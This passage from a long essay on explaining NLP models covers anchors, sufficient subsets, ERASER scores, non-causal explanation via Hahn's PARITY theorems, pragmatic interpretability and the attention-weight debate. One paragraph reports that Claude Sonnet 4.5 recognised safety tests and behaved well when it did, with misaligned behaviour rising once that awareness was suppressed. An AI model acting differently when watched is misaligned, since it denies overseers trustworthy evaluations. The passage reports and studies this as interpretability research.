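where f gives the model's label and D(z | A) is a distribution of texts that contain A but otherwise vary. The probability on the left is the anchor's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. To produce the texts, they replaced the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar words so that the sentences stayed coherent. For one classifier and the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor was "not" together with "bad".

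The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step, the program estimates the precision of the candidate rules by running the model on samples, and takes more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends each one. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the precision threshold. Coverage is the share of varied texts that contain all the words in the rule.

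Anchors can expose strange behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to a program that answers questions about pictures. When asked what animal a picture featured, the program correctly answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The program also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured.

They then tested whether people could use anchors to predict a model's outputs. The 26 participants, who had all taken or were taking a machine learning course, saw one explanation and then guessed the output on new cases, or answered "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of guesses that were right and, in brackets, the percentage of cases in which people guessed.

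| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 54.8 (79.6) | 68.3 (89.2) | 100.0 (43.1) |
| Predicting rearrest | 83.1 (63.5) | 98.1 (55.4) | 97.8 (24.6) |
| Questions about picture 1 | 61.5 (39.8) | 57.5 (71.5) | 93.0 (31.9) |
| Questions about picture 2 | 68.4 (30.8) | 76.3 (54.2) | 98.9 (27.3) |

People who saw an anchor guessed less often and were almost always right when they did. On the income task, people who saw a LIME explanation guessed correctly in about 61% of cases and wrongly in about 28%, while those who saw an anchor guessed correctly in about 43% and never guessed wrongly. This is good evidence that a sufficient condition helps people know when they can rely on an explanation. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, because an explanation can help people predict outputs without identifying what produced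 them. The advantage also varied. After a second explanation on the income task, people were right slightly less often with anchors (87.4%) than with LIME (89.9%).

### Searching for every sufficient subset

Carter and colleagues look for small sets of words that each keep the model's score above a threshold τ when every other word is masked. To mask a word, they replace the numbers that represent it with average values. They want three things from the collection of sets:

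- Each set reaches the threshold on its own.
- No smaller set inside it would also reach the threshold.
- The words outside all the sets don't reach the threshold together.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program masks one word at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the score least, until all the words are masked. It then restores words in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored words form the first sufficient input subset. The program masks that subset, repeats the search on the remaining words and stops when they no longer reach τ. Each search masks all the words before restoring any because the score can fall below τ and later rise above it again. For a 100-word review, finding the first subset takes 5,050 runs of the model.

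With τ = 0.5, the method gives different results for the two invented reviews. In "brilliant and moving", masking either word leaves a score of 0.95. If the program masks "brilliant" first, it finds "moving" as the first sufficient subset and "brilliant" as the second, then stops because the score with both words masked is 0.40, below the threshold. In "not bad", it masks "bad" first, since that leaves 0.35, while masking "not" would leave 0.05. Restoring "not" gives only 0.35, so the program also has to restore "bad", and the only sufficient subset contains both words. The method therefore finds two separate grounds for the first review's label, but only one for the second's, made up of both words together.

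The program doesn't always find the smallest possible subset. Carter and colleagues prove only that masking any one more word would bring the subset below the threshold, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one the search found.

They used the method on networks that predict how reviewers rated a beer's aroma. In one review, they found three separate subsets that were each enough for a positive prediction. The sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant to aroma were often not enough to preserve the network's decision. They also compared two networks of similar accuracy and found that the subsets for one were usually not enough for the other. Subsets for one network included "delicious" and "very nice", which suggests that it was poor at separating praise for the aroma from other praise, a weakness that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed.

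### Two scores in the ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these ideas into scores for comparing methods. Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. If p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the whole text, then

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)

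A low sufficiency score is good, because the model is then almost as confident on the rationale as on the whole text. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because the model then loses confidence without the rationale. For a single word, comprehensiveness is just the leave-one-out deletion score. The invented reviews give these results:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
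|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 |
| "moving" | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 |
| "bad" | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 |

Citing only "brilliant" scores very well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, whereas citing only "not" scores well on comprehensiveness but badly on sufficiency. Citing both words of a review gives a sufficiency score of 0, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.57 for "brilliant and moving" and 0.45 for "not bad".

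DeYoung and colleagues tested methods that rank words by importance. They averaged each method's sufficiency score, where lower is better, over rationales ranging from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. On film reviews, the scores were 0.093 for LIME, 0.097 for attention weights, 0.112 for gradients and 0.330 for words in random order. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 0.583, worse than random order at 0.487. The models were small and are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

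Some sufficiency scores were negative, meaning that the model was more confident when given only the rationale than when given the whole passage. LIME's score, for example, was −0.154 on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. ERASER counts a negative score as better than zero, which is reasonable if a rationale only has to secure the label, but not if it is supposed to reproduce the model's probability. Both scores also require running the model on texts with words missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

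### Enough against what background?

A word can pass one of these tests and fail another. The model gives "bad" alone a 0.05 probability of being positive, so the word secures a negative label when the rest of the text is missing. Adding "not" before it raises the probability to 0.85. Carter's search and ERASER's sufficiency score test words only with the rest of the text removed, whereas anchors must pass a test on a sample of texts with different surrounding words.

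The choice of background can greatly change the result. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) explains a negative label for the fragment "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". The anchors method, which replaces words at random, returned six of the seven words. When Watson and colleagues instead replaced words with a marker for unknown words, "choose" alone or "even" alone was enough for the negative label.

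Logical sufficiency is the strictest standard, since it requires the output to stay the same for every possible value of the other inputs. A prime implicant is a set of input values that meets this standard but would fail it if any value were removed. For "brilliant" to be sufficient by itself, the classifier would have to give a positive label to every text containing the word, even "a brilliant cure for insomnia". A classifier that uses context well probably has few short prime implicants, which is a good reason for anchors to require the same output on only 95% of a chosen set of texts.

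Pearl's probability of sufficiency is different again. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give Pearl's definitions for a possible cause X and an effect Y that are each either true or false:

probability of necessity = P(Y would have been false without X | X and Y are both true)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y would have been true with X | X and Y are both false)

Researchers still use these definitions, for example in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) gives an example with the whole numbers from 1 to 400. Let X be divisibility by 3 and Y divisibility by 6, and suppose that divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 can be changed independently. Every number divisible by 6 would stop being so if it were not divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. Of the 267 numbers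 not divisible by 3, the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6 if they were made divisible by 3. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 134/267, or about 0.5.

The probability of sufficiency can differ widely from an anchor's precision. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 reviews positive, and none of them contains "brilliant". Adding the word to every review changes 10 of the 40 negative labels to positive and no positive labels to negative. Now 70 of the 100 reviews are labeled positive, so the rule "if the review contains 'brilliant', it is positive" has a precision of 0.70 on these texts. The probability of sufficiency is 10/40 = 0.25, because it is calculated only over the reviews that were labeled negative before the word was added. A word with no effect would have a precision of 0.60 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.

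Pearl's definition of the probability of sufficiency avoids crediting a word for a label that was likely anyway. But the probability is calculated over cases where both the word and the label are absent, so a person who asks why this review got its label receives an answer about other reviews. Watson and colleagues use the term for the conditional probability of the output given the cited factor, which makes anchor precision a special case. They can also recover Pearl's quantity by choosing the right distribution of cases.

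### Causal claims and facts about a function

Sometimes the inputs affect one another, and then it matters whether we let them. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, uses a bank that grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

where savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000. The total is 250,000, so she gets the loan.

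Her income and deposit are weakly sufficient, which means that if we set them to these values and leave everything else alone, the loan follows. They are not directly sufficient, because direct sufficiency requires the loan to follow whatever values we give the other variables. If she hears that her income and deposit are enough and then spends 20,000 of her savings, the total drops to 150,000 and the bank refuses. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, since they bring the total above 225,000 even with no income.

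Beckers's preferred notion, strong sufficiency, adds a list of variables that nobody may interfere with. The applicant's income and deposit are strongly sufficient for the loan as long as nobody interferes with how her savings build up. This is more useful than either of the other answers because she learns both what secures the loan and what she must not interfere with.

Weak and strong sufficiency are causal claims about the applicant's finances, and we can't check them without knowing how income affects savings. We can check direct sufficiency, which matches the idea of a prime implicant, using only the bank's formula. Calculating an anchor's precision also requires no causal knowledge of the applicant's finances, only the model and a choice of cases to try. Beckers shows why this matters for advice with an example in which customers take out a safety deposit box when their savings exceed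 1,000,000, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. A model could learn this rule, making a box a perfect anchor for its output, but it would still be absurd to advise a poor applicant to rent one.

Most of this difference disappears for a text classifier. Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent if no input causes another. The words given to a classifier meet this condition, because a researcher can change one and leave the others as they were. If certain words secure the label whatever the other words are, they also secure it when a researcher inserts them. The same words are therefore sufficient whether sufficiency is treated as a causal claim or as a fact about a function.

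Beckers thinks associational measures are appropriate for explaining a model's own behaviour, but wants causal ones for guiding action. "Associational" is a slightly odd label for methods such as LIME, which run the model on altered inputs.

Even if we know the whole function, we can't work out any probability of sufficiency from it, because that also depends on how often particular texts occur. We also can't work out how a diner's review would have changed with better service. And because different programs can compute the same function, as the two sorting programs do, we can know that the input words are sufficient for the output without knowing which internal components produced it.

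### The whole text is always enough

Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve. A rule that quotes the entire input always secures the output, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but it explains nothing. When the model gives almost every text the same label, even an empty rule, with no conditions, is enough. Carter and colleagues' method returns no subset in such cases. They argue that it is hard to say what aspect of a text is responsible for a decision the model would reach anyway.

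The usual reply is to require minimality. Lei and colleagues penalize each selected word, anchors are chosen for high coverage, which favours short rules, and Carter and colleagues remove words until they can't remove another without losing the output. This works, but it makes the sufficiency view depend on a counterfactual claim. If a subset is minimal, removing any of its words would leave too little to secure the output, so each word is necessary when the model receives only that subset.

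Which set is minimal also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, "brilliant" is enough for a positive label, but at 0.96 the smallest sufficient set contains both "brilliant" and "moving". Minimal sets can also be large. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics. They concede that LIME may give more insight in such a case, although people might still generalise from it wrongly.

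### Selected words can carry the answer

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more serious problem for systems that first select words and then predict from them. The selecting program could compute the label and encode it in its choice of words, for example by selecting from the beginning of the text for one label and from the end for the other. The predicting program could then recover the label from this pattern without using the words' meaning. The selected words would be a completely sufficient rationale, but a person who read them would misunderstand how the system worked. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

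To find out whether the patterns carry such information, they trained another classifier to predict each system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei's system, it predicted 69% of decisions correctly on IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%. For FRESH, whose developers train the two programs separately, it predicted 54% and 35% correctly.

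As Jacovi and Goldberg say, these results show that the signal is available but not that the predicting program uses it. A selector that picks words only for their relevance might leave a pattern too. If people tend to put praise at the end of a review and complaints in the middle, the position of the relevant words will reveal the label. But the results undermine the claim that such systems are faithful by construction, which DeYoung and colleagues accepted when they scored these systems only on their agreement with human annotators.

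A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector chooses a negative label because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. People rarely give that kind of reason, and the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, so it passes "disappointed" to the predicting program, which outputs "negative". That word was enough to secure the output, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have made the output positive.

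Their remedy is to reverse the order, so that the model first makes its decision from the whole text. A selector then looks for words on which the same model reaches the same decision, and the system checks that the two decisions match. The selector can no longer influence the decision, so it can't pass a secret signal. Accuracy doesn't suffer either. The rationale now serves only as evidence that supports the decision, and it may not include all the evidence the model used.

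This solves the signalling problem, but an explanation could still omit "Iran". If the model labels the whole review negative because of "Iran" but would also label "disappointed" negative on its own, an explanation that cites only "disappointed" passes the check. Carter's search might do better, since it keeps looking after it finds one subset and would also list "Iran" if that word were enough by itself. If "Iran" isn't enough by itself, someone has to change it in the full review and see whether the label changes, which is a test of necessity.

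## The view that explanations need not be causal

Changing the word "Iran" in a film review is a sensible way to find out whether it affected the review's label. Other questions are less obviously about influence. Suppose a thousand models of the same design all fail at a task, however long their developers train them. A researcher could trace the computation inside each model and explain each failure causally, but still not know why the design fails. A proof that no model of that design can do the task would account for every failure at once, without mentioning any event inside any model. Defenders of non-causal explanation think the proof is the better answer, even for someone who has all the causal details.

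### Three families of theories

Grimsley and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too narrowly on causal explanation, partly because they so often hear that correlation is not causation. Grimsley and colleagues sort philosophers' theories of explanation into three families.

| Family | Theory | What explains an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Deductive-nomological | A deduction of the outcome from laws and particular conditions |
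| Logical | Unification | A pattern of argument that also fits many other phenomena |
| Causal | Transmission | The process that produced the outcome, which we trace by following a signal or mark |
| Causal | Interventionist | The way the outcome would vary if someone changed its causes |
| Functional | Pragmatic | A true and relevant answer to a why-question |
| Functional | Psychological | Whatever gives people a sense of understanding |

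Hempel's model is in the first row and Woodward's account in the fourth. Functional theories define explanation by the job it does for people.

Grimsley and colleagues believe that nobody can change one part of a deep network in the isolated way Woodward requires, and they conclude that only non-causal explanations of such networks are possible. They advise researchers to stop equating explanation with tracking causes. But if causal explanations were impossible, non-causal ones might be impossible too. Grimsley and colleagues admit that most theories of explanation need statements or premises that people can pick out and grasp, and a network that nobody can interpret doesn't supply these. Each kind of non-causal explanation therefore needs its own defence. Grimsley and colleagues recommend three kinds, which philosophers developed by studying mathematics and physics.

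### Bridges, atoms and fluids

Their example of a mathematical explanation is the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she arrives by one bridge and leaves by another. Any area that is neither the start nor the end of the walk must therefore have an even number of bridges, so at most two areas can have an odd number. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number (one had five bridges and the others had three each), so the walk was impossible.

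This explanation doesn't mention anything that any walker did. The philosopher Marc Lange calls such cases explanations by constraint. He thinks they rely on facts that are necessary in a stronger sense than causal or physical laws are, according to the *Introduction* to a book of essays on non-causal explanation (Reutlinger and Saatsi, 2017). Neither walking faster nor different laws of physics would have helped.

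In a structural-model explanation, a model of the system explains the phenomenon, provided that somebody can justify the connection between the model and the phenomenon. In Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, for example, the electron circles the nucleus in one of a series of fixed orbits, and its energy in orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. When the electron falls from the third orbit to the second, it releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, which is the energy of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Electrons don't travel in such orbits, so the model is wrong about the process that produces the light. It can still explain the line because quantum mechanics gives the same energy levels. The simple model that LIME fits to a classifier would need a similar justification.

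A minimal-model explanation shows why very different systems behave alike. Every ordinary fluid has a critical point, at which its liquid and gas become indistinguishable. As different fluids approach their critical points, the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks in almost exactly the same way. Physicists explain this by averaging over larger and larger groups of molecules, which shows that the molecular details stop mattering. A very simple model of particles on a grid can therefore predict how the difference shrinks in all the fluids. Grimsley and colleagues think this approach may be especially promising for language research, because the mathematics doesn't have to match the system part by part.

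### A theorem about attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) provides a real candidate for a mathematical explanation. One of its tasks, PARITY, is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. We do the same calculation when we work out whether nested negations, such as "it is not true that it is not true that the film is good", affirm or deny a statement.

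Hahn's first result concerns hard attention, where each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. He fixes a small share of the symbols so that the heads in the first layer attend to them. Each of those heads then depends on only a few symbols, so he can remove the layer and repeat the step with the next one. In the end, the output depends on at most c symbols, however long the string is. Suppose the string has 1,000 symbols, 900 of them remain free, and c is 50. At least 850 free symbols then have no effect on the output, but changing any of them changes the correct answer. The model will therefore be right on only half of the strings that contain the fixed symbols.

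His second result is about ordinary attention. Suppose the weights are equal and each symbol's value is the symbol itself, 0 or 1. The weighted average is then the fraction of 1s, so changing one symbol moves it by 0.1 in a string of 10 symbols but only by 0.001 in a string of 1,000. Hahn proves more generally that, for any fixed set of parameters, changing one symbol other than the last changes the model's final internal values by at most a constant divided by the string's length. If the rest of the computation is smooth enough, the model gives almost the same probabilities to two long strings that differ in one symbol, and therefore in whether their number of 1s is even or odd, so its probabilities become no more informative than guesses.

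This second result limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 never makes a mistake. Hahn notes that an equally strong result about accuracy would have settled a major open problem in computational complexity.

The proofs hold for any parameters, so they don't cite any particular attention weight or training example. They do show that a different architecture or an easier task would have made a difference. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, so it can store whether the number of 1s so far is even and switch whenever it reads a 1. A single symbol can then change its final state completely, even in a long string. A model with hard attention can do an easier task, such as checking whether a string consists only of 1s, because one head can look for a 0.

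### Does the theorem explain the failure?

Hahn's theorem does not seem to explain why transformers trained on PARITY fail in practice, because a transformer can solve PARITY at every length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built one with two layers and two heads per layer. The first layer averages over the string to get the share of 1s and uses it to mark position k, where k is the number of 1s. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even.

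The output is as close to chance as Hahn's result requires. For a string of 99 symbols, the probability of the right answer is at most 0.50005. But Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a model's internal values, can magnify this tiny margin over chance until the probability is almost 1. This works only without the small constant that programmers usually add to keep the calculation stable. With the constant, layer normalization still helps, but less as strings get longer.

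Chiang and Cholak confirmed that training doesn't find such a solution. Transformers can solve PARITY but don't learn to, so we can't explain their failure by saying that the task is impossible for them. Hahn's theorem is still true, but it depends on a smoothness assumption that layer normalization can break. How well a mathematical explanation applies to a real system depends on how closely the system fits its assumptions.

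Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, have a better explanation. They use a quantity called average sensitivity. For a function f with two possible outputs, 1 and −1, it is

asₙ(f) = average, over all strings of length n, of the number of single-symbol changes that alter f

For PARITY, changing any one symbol changes the answer, so the average sensitivity, asₙ(f), is n. If the task is to report the first symbol, only changing that symbol matters, so the average sensitivity is 1. Hahn and Rofin then ask how much a transformer's output changes, in squared difference, when all its parameters are shifted slightly in a random direction. They prove that for long strings this change is at least about asₙ(f)/n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For PARITY the bound is about 1, the same change as if every output moved to 0, halfway between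 the two answers. For reporting the first symbol, the bound falls towards zero as strings get longer.

A transformer that solves PARITY on long strings is therefore fragile, because almost any tiny change to its parameters ruins it. Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. The models trained on PARITY became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while those trained on three less sensitive functions were far less fragile, and their fragility barely grew with length. The difficulty disappeared when they had a model output the running parity after each symbol, since each step then depends only on the previous parity and the current symbol. These models remained robust on strings of around 300 symbols.

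Someone who thinks all explanation is causal can point out that giving the model room to write intermediate steps is an intervention that removes the problem, so the lack of room was a cause of the failure. A defender of non-causal explanation can reply that the people of Königsberg could have built another bridge, but nobody could have changed the fact that explains why the walk was impossible, which is that four areas with odd numbers of bridges rule it out.

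The defender is right about Königsberg, but only partly right about PARITY. The theorem describes which sets of parameters work. To explain why training misses them, we also need to know how training changes the parameters, a causal process that Hahn and Rofin say their theory doesn't cover. Their theory is also limited to models in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in generative language models each position usually attends only to earlier ones. The best available explanation of the failure combines a mathematical constraint with a still incomplete causal account of training.

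This resembles the philosopher Michael Strevens's view of several supposedly non-causal explanations. According to Reutlinger and Saatsi, he argues that the mathematics in them helps scientists grasp the causes involved.

The theorem also explains very little about single outputs. If a model labels one particular string "even", Hahn's proofs don't explain why it didn't choose "odd". This fits Lewis's claim that particular events have only causal explanations, but *There are Non‐Causal Explanations of Particular Events* (2016) defends the opposite view. It argues that every explanation assumes a contrast, and that in some contrasts the factor that makes the difference isn't a cause. On this view, the hard-attention theorem could explain why a particular model got at least one long string wrong instead of getting them all right, but not which strings it got wrong.

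### Counterfactual without being causal

Causal theories dominated the philosophy of explanation in the 1990s and 2000s. Reutlinger and Saatsi describe three ways to respond to cases like the bridges. Causal reductionists try to show that these explanations give causal information after all. Pluralists accept several kinds of explanation, each with its own theory. Monists look for one theory that covers both causal and non-causal explanations.

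Reutlinger is a monist who holds that causal and non-causal explanations both work by showing how the outcome depends on the factors they cite. In the bridges example, removing any one bridge would have left only two landmasses with an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. His account also covers a favourite example in this literature, in which nobody can divide 23 strawberries equally among three people. With 24 strawberries, they could have.

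Woodward has also moved in this direction. His original account required the answers to what-if questions to describe the results of interventions. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explores three ways to relax this requirement, one of which keeps the what-if questions but drops the interventions. For example, Kleiber's law says that an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly with its mass to the power 3/4. A well-known explanation derives this power from the geometry of the branching vessels that carry blood. The derivation gives a power of d/(d + 1) for a body with d dimensions, so in a two-dimensional world the power would be 2/3. This answers a what-if question, but nobody can intervene on the number of dimensions of space. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, also use Kleiber's law, and argue that Woodward's account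 of regularities would be better without its causal part.

Another way is to let mathematical or conceptual truths support the answers to what-if questions, as they do for the bridges. The last is to drop the what-if requirement to make room for explanations that show what is irrelevant. Minimal models, for example, explain why fluids behave alike by showing that swapping one kind of molecule for another would make no difference.

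A theory that drops interventions loses Woodward's way of ruling out the backwards flagpole explanation. The mathematics of bridges also lets us infer in both directions. If all the areas are connected and the walk is impossible, we can infer that more than two areas have odd numbers of bridges. But the impossibility of the walk doesn't explain why the city built its bridges where it did. Lange offers an account of which facts come first in explanations by constraint. Reutlinger and Saatsi still list the problems of Hempel's model among the open questions for non-causal theories.

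For input words, it matters little whether we call the counterfactuals causal, and the same was true of sufficiency. The middle position mainly implies that a non-causal explanation must still let us answer what-if questions. We can answer some of these with a theorem about attention, but none with an attention heatmap alone.

### Who is asking

In the pragmatic theory, associated mainly with Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The question includes a contrast (why this rather than that?) and a standard for what counts as relevant.

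Which word explains an output can depend on what we compare the output with. The invented classifier gives "not bad" a probability of 0.85. If someone asks why the probability is 0.85 rather than the 0.05 that "bad" gets alone, the answer is "not". If they ask why it is 0.85 rather than the 0.35 that "not" gets alone, the answer is "bad".

What counts as relevant also varies. A reader may want to know which words mattered, while a developer may want to know which training examples did. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Is Attention Explanation?* that if we ignored the person who receives the explanation, the most faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself. A list of all its parameters is complete, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model.

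The pragmatic theory of explanation gives us good reasons to ask what a person wants to know before explaining anything to her. But if people could choose any standard of relevance, any true statement could be an explanation. Someone might say that a classifier labels the review "not bad" positive because the review is two words long. The review is that long, so to reject this explanation we have to show that length doesn't make the difference, for example by trying other two-word reviews. Even after we use the pragmatic theory to choose a question, we may still need a causal test to answer it.

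### Judging interpretability by results

Another kind of pragmatism is about how to judge research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a long-term goal, called a North Star, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes the change as a move towards work that researchers can check empirically.

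One of the team's examples comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal values on a single pair of prompts to find a steering vector, a list of numbers representing this awareness. Subtracting the vector from the model's internal values raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers learned that the 0% result was misleading, even though they understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

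The team's own work in 2024 is a less successful example. They spent much of that year on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal values as combinations of a few features, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. They measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the original values, but later found it hard to say what a given improvement in accuracy meant. They learned more by testing whether classifiers based on a few of these features coped better with unfamiliar data, as they had expected, and found that for the most part they did not.

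This approach emphasizes usefulness but is compatible with causal explanation. Subtracting a vector is an intervention, and Google DeepMind counts predicting the results of interventions as a legitimate proxy task. The team is pragmatic in that it lets researchers stop once a partial explanation is good enough for the job, without showing that it is complete or unique.

### What success on a task rules out

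Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it is evidence about other situations. For that, it must rule out other explanations of the model that would do equally well on the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

Suppose that researchers build a lie detector from a model's internal values, and it catches 95% of the lies in their test. The detector might respond to an intention to deceive, or it might respond to phrases such as "I should lie now", which appeared in 95% of the test cases. Both accounts fit the test results, but a detector that relied on the phrases would miss lies that came without them. Joshi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the sparse-autoencoder classifiers failed on unfamiliar data. In their view, the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

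A pragmatist can accept most of this. The team at Google DeepMind gives the lie detector that relies on explicit admissions as an example of a bad result, and tells researchers to test their methods on different data and look for ways a proxy could mislead them. The team also says that when researchers suppress a model's awareness of tests, the main difficulty is checking that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. Pragmatists can add that no finite set of tests rules out every rival explanation, and that for a given job they only need to rule out those that would make the method fail. Joshi and colleagues partly agree, since they say that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about a model's internal structure. They also accept that extensive testing is some evidence that a method is reliable, and they haven't yet shown that their own framework can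 be used to predict failures.

The disagreement matters most when researchers can't test the situation they care about. Google DeepMind is ultimately concerned with future models, which it expects to differ from today's in important ways. Past success gives some reason for confidence in a method, but a change in the models could remove whatever made it work. Joshi and colleagues have the better argument here, because judging whether the method will work on future models requires some idea of why it worked before, and that is at least partly a causal question.

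### Explanations that only sound causal

Grimsley and colleagues worry about abandoning causal explanation because, they say, attention-based methods produce explanations that look causal even when they aren't. In their view, these explanations, which they call "causal fake news", belong under the psychological theory because they succeed by giving people a sense of understanding.

False explanations are dangerous because people act on them. A regulator might enforce a law based on a false idea of how a model works, and a developer might spend months fixing a part of the model that made no difference. Some researchers deliberately generate reasons that are easy to understand but not true of the model. Grimsley and colleagues don't reject this work, but they say its supporters still have to explain what would make such reasons successful.

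The worry applies more to some of the explanations they recommend than to others. Few people would read the Königsberg proof as a story about what happened to a particular walker, but a heatmap is much easier to misread. Suppose the invented classifier gave "brilliant" an attention weight of 0.7 in "brilliant and moving". A reader would probably conclude that the positive label depended on that word, although deleting it barely changes the probability. A writer can accurately caption the colours as attention weights without any further test, but would need evidence about what happens when someone changes the word or its weight to claim that the colours show why the review got its label.

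## Whether attention weights can be tested by changing them

To find out what attention weights do, a researcher can run a model up to the attention step, replace the computed weights with others, and finish the computation. If the output barely changes when most of the weight moves to different words, a heatmap of the original weights looks like a poor guide to why the model gave that output. Experiments of this kind started a dispute in 2019 about attention and about what such experiments measure.

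### Why a large change can do nothing

Suppose a text has two positions with the single-number values 2.0 and 1.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average is

0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.99

and with the weights swapped it is

0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.91

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns these averages into probabilities of about 0.880 and 0.871. Moving most of the weight has lowered the probability by 0.009. If the second value were −1.9, the same swap would change the average from 1.61 to −1.51 and the probability from 0.83 to 0.18. The effect of moving weight therefore depends on how much the values differ, which a heatmap doesn't show.

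The logistic function can also hide a difference between values. With values of 6 and 5, the swap changes the probability only from 0.997 to 0.994, although these values are ten times as far apart as 2.0 and 1.9. When a classifier is very confident, almost any change to its attention weights will appear to have little effect.

Sometimes changing the attention weights has no effect. If three positions have values 2, 1 and 0, the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of 1, and so do the weights 0, 1 and 0. In a real model each value is a list of numbers, but different weights can still give the same average if the text is long enough. Bibal and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Gino Brunner and co-authors that splits a transformer's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not.

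### Shuffled weights and opposite weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention on text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. They began by comparing its attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ:

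τ = (pairs of words ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as random rankings would on average. The table gives the average τ for several tasks, with a range where the two labels gave different results. The averaging model in the third column processes each word on its own, so the value at a position depends only on the word there.

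| Task | Gradients, recurrent model | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

For film reviews, attention and gradients ranked a little over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order. A low rank correlation (τ) shows that the two rankings can't both be right about importance, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Jain and Wallace say they don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who dispute most of the paper, found this comparison convincing. But according to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and co-authors later found only slight agreement among explanation methods generally,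 and concluded that researchers should not judge a method by its agreement with others.

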